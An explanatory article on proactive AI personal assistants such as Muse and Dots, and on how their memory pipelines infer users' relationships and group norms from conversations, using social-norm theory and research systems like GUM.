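# Proactive personal assistants and the risks of inferring a user's relationships and group norms from conversations

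## Personal assistants that act without being asked

A proactive assistant is an AI program that makes suggestions or takes actions without being asked. The user gives it access to an inbox, a calendar or other accounts, and it checks them, sends reminders, drafts replies and runs errands. Meta and OpenAI both released assistants of this kind in September 2026. To stay useful from week to week, a proactive assistant has to keep a record of its user. Most errands involve other people, so the record soon describes friends, relatives and colleagues as well. Many of those descriptions are guesses drawn from conversations, and the people described may never have used the product.

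### The parts of an assistant

A proactive assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. The model can only write, so a language-model agent combines it with software that carries out its written instructions. For example, the model might write an instruction to search the inbox for messages from the landlord. The software runs the search and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next instruction. This continues until the task is finished or requires a decision from the user.

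The model works only from the text it is given, and the context window is the limit on how much text that can be. Years of mail and chat are far too much to load for every task, and nothing in the window carries over to the next conversation by itself. To provide a lasting memory, the software saves short statements, called memory entries, outside the model ("the user's sister is vegetarian") and later copies the ones that look relevant back into the window. An assistant's user model is the set of stored facts and guesses it consults when it answers or acts.

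An assistant's memory can be very simple. In *LlamaPIE*, Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that whispers one to three words into the wearer's ear during a conversation. Its memory is often only about a hundred words of plain text, consisting of a short biography and two recent events.

Connected accounts are the services a user lets the assistant access, such as email, calendars, shared documents and shops. The assistant can read information in these accounts and act through them, and a user may allow one without the other. According to Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), people choose whether its assistant, Muse, only reads their email or can also send messages for them.

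An ordinary chatbot responds only when someone types, but a proactive assistant has to keep deciding whether to act. Chen and colleagues used a separate, small model for this decision. It follows the live transcript of the conversation and predicts at each pause whether the wearer needs help. A larger model writes the whispered message only if the small model predicts a need, and it can still return nothing if it finds none. On recordings of real interviews, the system responded about 6% of the time.

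### From office agents to consumer products

The idea is more than thirty years old. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), from the MIT Media Lab, described two programs that learned office chores by watching the user, one for handling email and one for managing a calendar. Each program recorded what the user did in each situation, such as filing every message from a certain mailing list in a certain folder. When a new message or invitation arrived, the program found the most similar past cases and chose an action based on what the user had done in them. It also computed a confidence level from how closely those cases matched the new one, how consistent they were with one another and how many there were.

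The user set two thresholds for each kind of action, which determined what the program did next. It offered a suggestion above the "tell-me" threshold and acted without asking above the higher "do-it" threshold. The user could call up a report of everything it had done on its own. Maes and Kozierok expected people to set the do-it threshold higher for actions that are hard to reverse.

The calendar manager already stored a little social information. It kept ratings of how important the user considered other people on the system, because whether someone accepts a meeting depends a good deal on who is calling it. After a wrong suggestion, it asked the user whether one of these ratings had caused the error and, if so, adjusted it.

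Maes argued in the 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, which Elon University excerpts in its database of early predictions about the internet, that existing interfaces made the user start every task and monitor every event, and that this did not suit the growing number of untrained users. Maes proposed an agent that behaves like a personal assistant and learns its job from its user and from agents that help other users. Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* quotes a 1995 interview in which Maes expected people to ask who is responsible for an agent's actions, for instance when it buys something its owner does not want.

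Researchers at SRI, an institute in California, later studied when an assistant should act. *Like an intuitive and courteous butler* (Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues, 2009) describes the design of a desktop assistant for managing tasks. An extra layer of reasoning finds actions that might help and determines when it would be appropriate to take them. It draws on the program's beliefs about what the user is doing, an account of what users want and a model of helpfulness. *The Design of a Proactive Personal Agent for Task Management* (Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues, 2012) presents the design again in a journal article.

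Two members of the team, Myers and Yorke-Smith, had earlier drawn up nine principles for proactive behaviour: help should be valuable, pertinent, competent, unobtrusive, transparent, controllable, deferent, anticipatory and safe. Several of these concern manners as much as engineering; "deferent", for example, means gracefully unimposing. Chen and colleagues still used the principles in 2025 to generate training dialogues and score the results.

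These early systems worked only within an office program or a desktop, and the MIT researchers had to specify by hand which features of a message their software would consider. Siri and Alexa reached far more people but mostly waited for commands. In *Profoundly Proactive*, an investor's column on the new assistants, Siegler (2026) attributes the change partly to language models, which can handle open-ended tasks, but mainly to products now starting the interaction. Siegler says a startup called Instinct led the way by messaging users from the outset about what it could do for them. When an assistant waits for requests, many people don't ask for anything because they have too many options.

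### Muse and Dots

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users must be at least 18, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

The product is for adults only. Loosemore's *Here be dragons* (2026) noted that it reached Japan in late October, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union on 7 December.

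People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. Each user's Muse runs on a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. According to Meta, it can send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and make payments, and it keeps working on longer tasks after the user closes the app. It also keeps notes on the user and the people around them, and makes unprompted suggestions based on details the user mentioned only once.

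Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. A second program, the Sentinel, must clear anything Muse does that reaches the internet. Users can inspect a log of what Muse has done and plans to do, and can tell it to forget particular things. Meta says that it does not share the conversations with its advertising systems and that users can opt out of having their interactions used to train its models.

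OpenAI introduced Dots the same month. At first, people with personal accounts could get them only through ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people use it. On 2 December the company extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and then helping to rearrange the shifts.

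A Dot draws on the user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus* (Сизов, 2026) reports that it can connect to other services, including Gmail, Slack and Google Drive, through more than 10,000 plugins. It can reserve a restaurant table, order groceries, write an email in the user's name or watch a web page for changes, but purchases need the user's approval. OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses so they can arrange schedules in group threads, and to have them join meetings and answer questions. That would put the assistant in direct contact with people who have not chosen to use it.

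Figures for the size of Muse's audience measure different things:

- **Downloads.** The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million in the United States within 40 days of launch, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). It put seven-day retention at 30%.
- **Accounts.** More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).
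- **Weekly users.** Internal data behind The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million using it in some way.

The weekly count is probably out of date, because it dates from about 1 October, three weeks before the other two, when *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported only 5 million downloads. Later in October, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). With 10 million accounts, that would be about 2.5 million people a day. Zuckerberg also said that connecting email and calendars was a popular use, which matters here because both contain information about other people.

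No comparable count for Dots seems to be public. OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT as a whole has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, as reported in 东方财富网's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026).

### Why a helper needs to know about other people

Months before Muse appeared, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described the future of the company's AI as "rooted in the relationships and context already at the center of your life". This ambition has a practical reason, since many ordinary errands go wrong unless the assistant has some understanding of the user's social context: who the people around the user are, how they relate to the user and each other, and what they expect of one another.

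An assistant with a calendar and an address book can plan a dinner party by finding a free Saturday and inviting eight people. In Meta's example, Muse also recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before the invitations go out. But the evening can still go badly if two of the guests separated in the spring and the assistant has no record of it.

A reply to a manager is harder. If the manager asks, "Could you look at this over the weekend?", a well-written, polite refusal may be appropriate in one team and cause offense in another. Which it does depends on the team's group norm, a usually unwritten rule of conduct that members follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to do the same.

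Or the user wants a leaving present for a colleague. The assistant can match the colleague's tastes and the user's budget and still choose badly, because everyone in that office puts a few dollars into a shared envelope and an expensive personal gift would embarrass them all. Better writing or faster booking would not fix any of these errands, because the fact the assistant needs is not in the request.

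When the assistant does have such facts, it helps, though often modestly. Siegler describes daily reminders to answer a message before its deadline, and searches that turned up related emails that would have taken many minutes to find by hand. Siegler argues that saving even five minutes a task adds up, particularly on chores that people put off until it is too late. These are one enthusiast's impressions, and Siegler adds that people will switch off an assistant that interrupts too often or makes suggestions that seem creepy.

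For some people the help could matter much more. Chen and colleagues suggest that a discreet prompt during a conversation could supply a name or an event to an older person with progressive memory loss, or help someone with autism or social anxiety to interpret social cues. They did not test either use. In their user study, 15 participants read a passage and then answered questions about it in an interview setting. Accuracy rose from 37% to 87% with the assistant, and participants found it much less disruptive than consulting ChatGPT. The result is encouraging for memory support, though the group was small. It is weak evidence that the assistant could help with social cues, because recalling a passage does not require judging what another person means or feels.

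Suppose an assistant reads a few curt messages between a user and her brother, concludes that they have fallen out, and leaves him off the guest list for her birthday. What has it stored about the two of them, and how often are such conclusions correct? Perhaps it should have asked her first, or done nothing. The brother never agreed to appear in the record, and it is unclear whether his sister can agree on his behalf. Someone who wants to know whom she no longer speaks to may also get hold of the record.

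## What it means to model a user's relationships and group norms

Maya, an invented user, has a proactive assistant that can read her messages and calendar and make payments. In March she lent her sister Priya $800 for a car repair. By May Priya had not paid it back, and they argued on the phone. That night Maya wrote to the assistant: "She only calls when she wants something. I'm done with her." A month later Maya asks it to plan a family party for their mother's seventieth birthday. Priya takes their mother to her hospital appointments and talks to the doctors. Maya also chats most days with a six-person group of old friends. One of them, Tom, drinks heavily, and the group has an unspoken rule that nobody brings it up.

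The assistant might save four memory entries from this: "Priya is Maya's sister", "Maya and Priya are estranged", "Priya handles their mother's care" and "nobody mentions Tom's drinking". Maya probably told the assistant outright that Priya is her sister, but the assistant inferred the estrangement from what she wrote. A holistic user model holds entries like these next to facts about Maya herself, covering her family, work and friendships together. The entries look alike in a list, but different facts make them true, and different people can know those facts.

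| Kind of claim | Maya's case | What makes it true | Who can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Priya is Maya's sister | Birth or adoption; for other labels, a marriage, a contract or a shared understanding | Both people, their relatives, often a public register |
| Quality | Maya and Priya are estranged | How each sister feels about the other and treats her | Each sister knows her own side and guesses at the other's |
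| Role | Priya handles their mother's care | What Priya does, and the family's understanding that it is hers to do | Priya, Maya, their mother and others who rely on the arrangement |
| Group norm | Nobody mentions Tom's drinking | What the friends believe about each other's conduct and expectations | Each friend in part, none of them for certain |

### Labels, qualities and roles

Relationship labels are the easiest claims to get right because they change slowly and someone can usually check them, but they leave a lot out. In *Towards a unified user modeling language for engineering human centered AI systems*, Conrardy, Capozucca and Cabot (2025) found that most existing models of users' relationships recorded only that a relationship existed. Their modelling language adds one field for the relationship's type, such as relative, partner or colleague, and another for its quality.

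The two fields have to be separate because one label can cover opposite qualities. *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models read relationships from video, starts with two parent-child scenes, one warm and cooperative and the other tense and adversarial. To describe such differences, it scores relationships from -2 to +2 on six scales: how equal the two people's power is, how deeply they are involved, how pleasant or hostile they are, how personal or businesslike the relationship is, how lasting it is, and whether they cooperate or compete. "Estranged" combines several of these scales, but Maya and Priya may be hostile about the $800 and still cooperate well over their mother's appointments.

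To create the benchmark's answer key, GPT-5 generated a score for each person on each scale, and human annotators then changed about a quarter of the scores. A correct answer is therefore one that careful onlookers accept. That standard is workable for a video clip, but for Maya and Priya, onlookers' agreement would only be evidence, because ten cousins could agree that the sisters had fallen out and all be mistaken.

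A role adds duties. Suppose Priya has driven their mother to the hospital five times because Maya was traveling. This pattern of behavior becomes a role when the family counts on it, so that the clinic calls Priya first and Maya would have grounds to complain if Priya stopped without warning. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for assistants built around a person's long-term wellbeing, points out that the same person may be a parent, a patient, a worker and a caregiver at once, and concludes that an assistant has to adjust what it remembers, its tone and how much initiative it takes to the relationship at hand. For the birthday party, Priya's role matters more than the quarrel. An assistant that stored only the estrangement might leave her out of the planning, although she is the one who knows which days their mother has treatment.

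### When a silence is a norm

"Nobody mentions Tom's drinking" can describe a habit or state a rule, and only the rule is a group norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri worked out the difference in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of a book on social norms. On this account a rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

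1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to follow it, provided that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that the others might reward or punish them.

The word "provided" makes Bicchieri's test counterfactual. A rule passes only if a member would no longer want to follow it if she came to believe that the others did not follow it or did not expect her to. Brushing one's teeth fails the test because people would go on doing it whatever their neighbors did. A moral conviction can fail it too. If one of Tom's friends would keep quiet about his drinking even in a group that discussed it freely, that friend has a personal rule, and the friend's silence is not evidence of a group norm.

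Bicchieri also separates social norms from conventions such as traffic rules, where people mostly want to do what everybody else does. Social norms apply to situations where interests partly conflict but everyone can gain from restraint. Any of the friends might feel better for saying something to Tom, or enjoy a joke at his expense, but if they all did, they would lose the easy company that keeps the group together.

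Suppose the assistant searches two years of the group chat and finds no mention of Tom's drinking. The friends may have a norm against mentioning it. But most of them may not have noticed it, or they may talk about it in person or in a second chat without Tom. They may also have each decided separately that it is none of their business. When people obey a rule against doing something, there is no behavior to observe, and Bicchieri argues that nobody can tell such a rule from a mere absence of the behavior without finding out what the people involved believe and expect. More messages of the same kind would not help, since all these explanations predict the same silence.

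Seeing someone break the norm would be better evidence. Say a friend's new partner joins the chat and asks how much Tom had on Saturday. Nobody replies, and a minute later someone messages the partner privately: "We don't go there." That exchange shows both an expectation and a mild sanction. The sanctions Bicchieri describes for breaking a norm range from gossip to open censure to ostracism, so much of the evidence is likely to be in private conversations that Maya's assistant never sees.

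Norms can also exist where nobody is visibly following them. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favors. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help, which they would then have to repay. An observer who counted returned favors would have found few and might have concluded that the norm no longer existed, even though it was the reason people made these repairs at night. Tom's friends might do something similar by meeting only for breakfast.

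People may follow a norm that they dislike. Each of the friends might want somebody to talk to Tom but say nothing, because each takes the others' silence to mean that they want silence. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. An assistant could correctly infer that the group has a norm of not mentioning the matter, but it would be wrong about all five people if it also inferred that they want it kept quiet. Members' reports of each other's views are also unreliable. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which every Oregon landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

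Maya may never have put the rule into words. Bicchieri offers her definition as a reconstruction of what supports a norm. People usually follow norms automatically and notice their expectations only when someone violates them, which limits what an assistant can learn by asking.

A norm applies within a particular group, which can be as small as a few friends. The modelling language that Conrardy and colleagues propose has no obvious way to record which group a norm belongs to. It treats norms as part of culture, which it describes by the user's religion and position on scales such as collectivism versus individualism. One set of scores for Maya cannot record that her family discusses money loudly at dinner while her friends never do.

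*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) provides a loose illustration. One of the researchers added a personal assistant called Liv to several of his own group chats. A Brazilian Portuguese group became shy and quiet, members of another asked bluntly who Liv was, and in a third he asked each member separately for consent. Some friends created a new group just to try to break the assistant. The paper treats this variety as a sign that norms for AI in group chats have not yet developed. That seems right, since a first reaction is not a shared expectation, but the variety also shows that one group's response is a poor guide to another's.

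### Four ways of relating, and what a payment means in each

Norms also govern pairs of people, and the anthropologist Alan Fiske provides the most useful vocabulary for describing them. Fiske (2025) writes in *Meaning to Relate* that people use four models to coordinate nearly all of social life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory*, he drew on Max Weber, Jean Piaget and Paul Ricoeur, then explored the theory among the Moose people of Burkina Faso.

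In communal sharing, people treat each other as the same in some respect that matters, and pool what they have. In authority ranking, a superior is entitled to deference and owes guidance and protection in return. In equality matching, people keep things even by taking turns, sharing equally or returning favors in kind. In market pricing, people use proportions, such as prices, wages and interest rates.

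In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) compare the four relational models to scales of measurement. Communal sharing only sorts people by whether they belong to the group. Ranking puts people in order without specifying how far apart they are. Equality matching allows addition and subtraction, and market pricing allows ratios, so people can weigh unlike things against each other. A calculation that makes sense in one model can be meaningless or offensive in another.

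Suppose Priya drives Maya to the airport, and the assistant suggests that Maya send her $40. If Priya were a taxi driver, the payment would be correct, and thanking her warmly without paying would be theft. If the two were colleagues in a car pool, $40 would be puzzling, because Maya would owe Priya a turn at driving. In Fiske and Tetlock's example, a newcomer to a car pool offers to drive less often than the others because she has a Mercedes. The trade is easy to calculate, but the offer grates because a more comfortable car doesn't make up for driving fewer turns. If Priya were Maya's boss, their ranks would determine who defers to whom, but not how much Maya should send.

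Close sisters may find the money insulting. People in a communal sharing relationship don't track who owes what, and Fiske and Tetlock argue that merely starting to do so damages the relationship. They ask readers to imagine a mother who nurses her sick child on condition that the child pay her $30 an hour, with interest, at the age of 21. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, give the milder example of a dinner guest who seems crass rather than fair when he takes out his wallet at the end of the evening and offers to pay the host.

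Some of these mistakes are worse than others. Based on pilot data, Fiske and Tetlock suggest that people react most strongly when someone brings prices into a communal relationship, and much less when someone treats a commercial relationship as communal, which can even seem nice. An assistant will therefore probably do less social harm if it treats the user's plumber as a friend than if it sends the user's sister an invoice.

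None of the models includes rules for when to use it. Those rules come mostly from culture and are often ambiguous or disputed. Most lasting relationships also combine several models. Maya and Priya may share food and clothes without keeping count, take strict turns hosting Christmas, and defer to the elder sister about their mother. "Priya and Maya are communal" is therefore too coarse to store. It is more useful to record which model they follow for one kind of interaction, such as lifts, meals or loans.

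Fiske also holds that all four models are innate. Studies of infants support this for three of them, but researchers have not yet tested infants' grasp of market pricing. Pinker and colleagues, summarizing earlier work by Fiske, count three main types and treat market pricing as a product of industrial societies. The airport payment example works whichever view is right, because it requires only that adults in Maya's family distinguish the models.

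### A claim about one person is a claim about two

What an act expresses about a relationship depends only on how the people involved understand it. Fiske describes lying face down before a Moose chief to ask permission to live in the village. If Fiske had lain down to look at a beetle, and the chief had known this, the same posture would have expressed nothing about rank. Similarly, the assistant's payment log shows that Maya sent Priya $800 in March, but not whether the money was a loan, a gift or repayment of money Priya had spent on Maya.

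Any fact the assistant stores about Maya's relationship with Priya is therefore also about Priya. She is a person described, meaning someone who appears in another person's user model. "They are estranged" attributes feelings and conduct to her on the evidence of one angry message that she did not write. (The discussion of consent covers what rights this gives her.) The assistant also cannot turn the claim into a trait of Priya's. Fiske notes that a person who ranks below someone in one setting may rank above the same person in another, as when an undergraduate coaches a soccer team that includes postdocs. "Priya is unreliable with money" would be the same kind of error if all that happened was one late repayment to one sister.

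Zhang and colleagues score every relationship twice, once for how A sees B and once for how B sees A, because the two may have different information and aims. An assistant could do the same. For example, it could record "Maya felt estranged from Priya on the night of 14 May", which Maya's own words support. "Priya feels estranged from Maya" would be a separate entry, for which there is so far no evidence.

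A holistic user model differs from simpler, familiar records mainly because it requires a view about matters such as what Priya feels or what Tom's friends expect of each other. A contact list holds names, numbers and perhaps a label. A preference list records what Maya likes, such as short emails and aisle seats, and she is the authority on nearly all of it. An advertising profile predicts what she will respond to, and it can make money even when it is wrong about her. If she shops for a niece, the profile may class her as a likely parent, and the advertisements may still work.

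The phrase "holistic user model" was used earlier for a model that recorded less about relationships. *MYRROR* (Musto, Polignano and colleagues, 2020) merged data from four social networks, Android phones and Fitbit devices into one profile covering demographics, interests, moods, personality, behavior, physical state and social connections. It stored each contact with the strength of the tie, computed from the number of phone calls or of interactions such as likes. This method would probably rate Maya's tie to Priya as very strong throughout the quarrel, because the sisters call each other constantly about their mother. The rating would be a fair measure of how much contact they have, but it would not measure the quality of that contact or record who does what for whom or the rules the family lives by.

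MYRROR's treatment of interests also shows why relationships need different handling. A new interest starts with a relevance of 1 and loses 0.01 a day unless fresh evidence arrives, so it eventually drops out of the profile. That is sensible for a passing enthusiasm for cycling, but if the same rule applied to relationships, a brother who writes twice a year would drop out of the profile between messages.

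"Holistic" refers to the range of such a record, not its completeness. Ding and colleagues regard a faithful digital copy of a whole person as an aspiration, partly because relationships and circumstances keep changing and sensors capture only some of them. They recommend building representations for an agreed purpose, recording the uncertainty in them, and letting the user correct them.

### Hard cases

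One of Maya's friends, Dev, answers every late arrival with "you're useless, why do we even invite you". This may be a sign of closeness, even though the words are hostile if read literally. A relationship's quality is defined by how the two people feel about and treat each other, and rudeness that would end a working relationship may be affectionate between friends. Pinker and colleagues make the same point with the example that people take a shrimp from a spouse's plate but not from the boss's. But Maya may have minded the insults for years, even if Dev means them fondly. In that case, their feelings differ, and "they tease each other" is Dev's account of the friendship. If the group does have a norm that permits such insults, it may not extend to an assistant that drafts one in Maya's name.

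"I'm done with her" is harder to interpret because Maya said it herself. But a user's statement settles only what she is in a position to know, and when angry she may not know her own mind well. Conrardy and colleagues distinguish emotions, which have a specific object and pass quickly, from moods, which last longer and have a less direct cause, and they treat relationships as separate from both. Maya's anger at Priya that night is an emotion. It gives the assistant reason to suspect something about the relationship, but the assistant can make a claim about the relationship only if the sisters' later feelings and conduct bear it out. An accurate entry records that Maya wrote these words, when she wrote them, and what had happened beforehand.

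Even unlimited evidence may not produce a single right answer about the loan. Maya may see the $800 as equality matching: she lent a sum and should get the same sum back. Priya may see it as communal, the sort of thing sisters do, especially when one of them spends every second Tuesday in a hospital waiting room. Pinker and colleagues link awkwardness to situations like this, where two people understand an ambiguous relationship differently. Fiske and Tetlock add that there is no higher rule for deciding between the models. If the sisters never agreed on terms, "Priya owes Maya $800" is Maya's position in a disagreement. The assistant can correctly store both positions, but it goes wrong if it stores Maya's as fact and starts sending Priya reminders.

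Bicchieri's account differs most from a count of messages when a norm is changing, because the friends' expectations can change while the assistant's two years of messages stay the same. Suppose Tom stops drinking in August and tells two of the friends that he would be glad to talk about it. Those two no longer expect silence of anyone, but the other three still do. Whether the rule remains a norm depends on how many members count as enough, and Bicchieri allows that each person may have a different threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a related view of norms as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations, since people who expect silence keep silent and so confirm the expectation. Such a norm can outlast its purpose for months, or collapse in an evening once the friends discover that they have all been discussing Tom in pairs.

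Some software avoids the problem by having people state their rules. SocialBot, the test system in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), runs in Microsoft Teams, and its users tell it in ordinary sentences what it must share about them. When they change a rule, its later answers change too. This suits rules that one person has the authority to set, so Tom could use it to say who may hear about his recovery. But no single friend has the authority to set the group's rule of silence. If the assistant asked the whole chat whether the subject was off limits, it would break the rule by asking. It could ask Maya in private, but she can report only what she believes the other five expect, and she may be as wrong about them as the Oregon landlords were about each other.

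## How an assistant builds the record from conversations

Maya typed a message about her sister on the night of 14 May. The assistant rewrote it several times, using the language model for most of the rewriting, before it became the memory entry "Maya and Priya are estranged". Products arrange these stages differently and often combine several in one request to the model. The stored texts below are invented, but the sequence is typical.

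### From a message to a memory entry

The software first collects new chat messages, plus new emails and calendar entries if Maya has connected those accounts. It usually keeps the sender and the time with each item.

> 14 May, 11:40 pm, Maya: "She only calls when she wants something. I'm done with her."

The record has lost little so far, but it has lacked Priya's side from the start because the argument happened on the phone and left no text.

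Next, the software sends the model the evening's conversation with an instruction to list anything about the user that may be useful later. The model outputs short third-person sentences.

> Maya feels used by a woman who only calls when she wants something. Maya has cut her off.

The record leaves out Maya's wording and most of her mood. She may have said "I'm done with her" because she had made a decision or just because she was at the end of a bad evening, but the model recorded it as something she did.

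The software still has to work out who the woman is. Maya mentioned both Priya and their mother that night, and the model picks Priya because of the phone call. A name can be ambiguous too. If Maya writes "Sam can't make Saturday", Sam could be her manager Samantha or her cousin Samir. To avoid attaching a true statement to the wrong person, the software has to compare clues, such as whom she mentioned last and who would normally have weekend plans with her.

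> Priya only calls Maya when she wants something. Maya has cut Priya off.

The entry now contains the model's best guess about who "she" was, with no sign that it was a guess. The model then fills in the type and quality of the relationship.

> Priya: Maya's sister. Estranged.

At this point the speaker drops out. Only Maya complained, but the label describes both sisters.

Before saving the entry, the software looks for older ones on the same subject and finds "Maya lent Priya $800 for a car repair", saved in March. The model then decides whether to keep the older entry, replace it or combine it with the new one.

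> Maya and Priya are estranged because Priya has not repaid $800.

The model has dropped both dates and added a cause that Maya didn't state. Long records are slow and expensive to use, so many systems periodically condense them into a profile.

> Family: close to her mother; estranged from her sister Priya (money).

This summary contains no link back to the message of 14 May. In June, Maya asks for help with her mother's birthday party, and the software searches the record for text with either shared words or a similar meaning. It finds the summary through the words "family" and "mother". It may not find an entry about Priya and the hospital appointments, which has less in common with a party. The software then copies what it found into the context window, above Maya's request.

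> About the user: Maya is close to her mother and estranged from her sister Priya.

The model planning the party has no other evidence about the sisters. Nothing in the text it has shows that the statement began as one angry message a month earlier, so leaving Priya off the guest list is a reasonable response.

Software can avoid much of this loss by storing each claim's provenance, meaning who said it, when, and whether they stated it or the model inferred it. It can also store an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

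### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that keeps most of this information. A General User Model, or GUM, accepts anything its underlying models can read, including screenshots, notifications and emails. Each input, called an observation, has a source and a timestamp. The system uses these observations to write propositions, which are plain sentences about the user. It links each proposition to the observations behind it and to a short explanation of the reasoning.

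Every proposition also has a confidence score between 0 and 1. When a wedding invitation appears on the screen, "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets 1.0 because the invitation is visible. "User needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4 because nobody has mentioned a suit. Given Maya's complaint, a GUM could store "Maya is angry with Priya" with high confidence and "Maya and Priya are estranged" with low confidence, and link both to the same message.

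New material first passes through a privacy check. The model uses the information it already has about the user to judge whether the material discloses something new, what kind of information it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether it should go any further. These questions come from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. In the paper's example, the check blocks a professor's bank password. But the check is designed to predict what the user would want, so Priya's expectations about Maya's messages would not count.

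If the material passes, the model writes its reasoning, then a proposition, then a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales. The researchers ask for a written score because the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words tend to be overconfident.

The system then looks for older propositions related to the new one. It scores them by the words they share, giving rare words more weight, and reduces the score with age:

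adjusted score = word score × exp(−2 × decay × age in days)

The model assigns each proposition a decay score. At 0.1, a proposition keeps 82% of its word score after a day and 25% after a week. At 0.6, it keeps 30% after a day and almost nothing after a week. "Priya is Maya's sister" would need a decay score close to zero for a search to still find it in June. An application can also turn off decay when it searches. The paper's examples are inconsistent about the direction of the scale. In one, "Author is a Ph.D. student" has a score of 1.0 to show that it lasts, but under the formula that score would make it fade fastest.

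The search picks propositions one at a time and penalizes those similar to ones already picked, so that it doesn't return many versions of the same fact. A language model then classifies the results as identical, similar or unrelated.

The model rewrites overlapping old and new propositions together. In one example, "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" and "User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting" each had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The model revised them into a stronger claim, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", and gave it a confidence of 10. In the same way, two quarrels in one spring could become "Maya is always in conflict with Priya". Revision can also lower confidence when the evidence conflicts. A proposition whose confidence falls to zero stays in the record for the user to see, but searches skip it by default.

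Shaikh and colleagues built a proactive assistant, Gumbo, on top of the GUM. Gumbo watches the user's screen and drafts five suggestions whenever the GUM gains a proposition. It shows a suggestion only if the expected benefit outweighs the disruption to the user, and it carries out work that has no irreversible effects, such as finding a place that rents suits. Users can read, edit and delete the propositions on a separate page.

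In the main test, eighteen people, mostly from the researchers' own university, each built a GUM from their last 200 emails. They then judged 30 propositions as true or false, ten from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. The full system was right 76% of the time and the cut-down versions 74% and 73%, but the difference was not significant. Retrieval and revision therefore did not make the propositions noticeably more accurate, but they did improve calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

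The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version without retrieval scored 0.36. Assigning 50% to every claim would have scored 0.25, and assigning every claim the average accuracy of 76% would have scored about 0.18, only slightly worse than the full system. Every proposition with the highest confidence was correct, which is the most useful finding for a cautious assistant.

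Many of these propositions were also fairly easy to infer, such as that someone travels often or finds a website's notifications annoying. Participants judged statements about themselves, and nobody asked the friends or colleagues who appeared in their mail. Participants flagged seven of the full system's 180 propositions as privacy violations. One participant, who flagged two, was surprised to see friends named. Another flagged three and said the GUM had treated the contents of a phishing email as the participant's own interests. The system had attributed a stranger's words to the user, which is another instance of the speaker problem.

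Five people then used Gumbo for five days, with no suggestions on the first day. All five were acquaintances of the researchers or of people the researchers knew. They judged 79% of the sampled propositions correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than assigning 50% confidence to every proposition. The paper still describes the system as calibrated and attributes the error to confidence scores that were too low.

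A quarter of the suggestions received one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. Another 21% were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Gumbo gave one participant a detailed moving plan based on the roommate, the budget and the date, although half of the conversation with the roommate had not been in English. The same participant was uncomfortable that Gumbo had saved inferences about sensitive topics. The privacy check had treated recording these topics as acceptable because the participant discussed them with other people.

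### What ChatGPT saved about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a widely used product. It analyzed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. Eighty regular users requested their chat histories from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated them, and the entries came from 65 of them. ChatGPT saves an entry by calling a tool named "bio", and each call leaves a trace in the exported history, so the researchers could match every entry to the message that triggered it.

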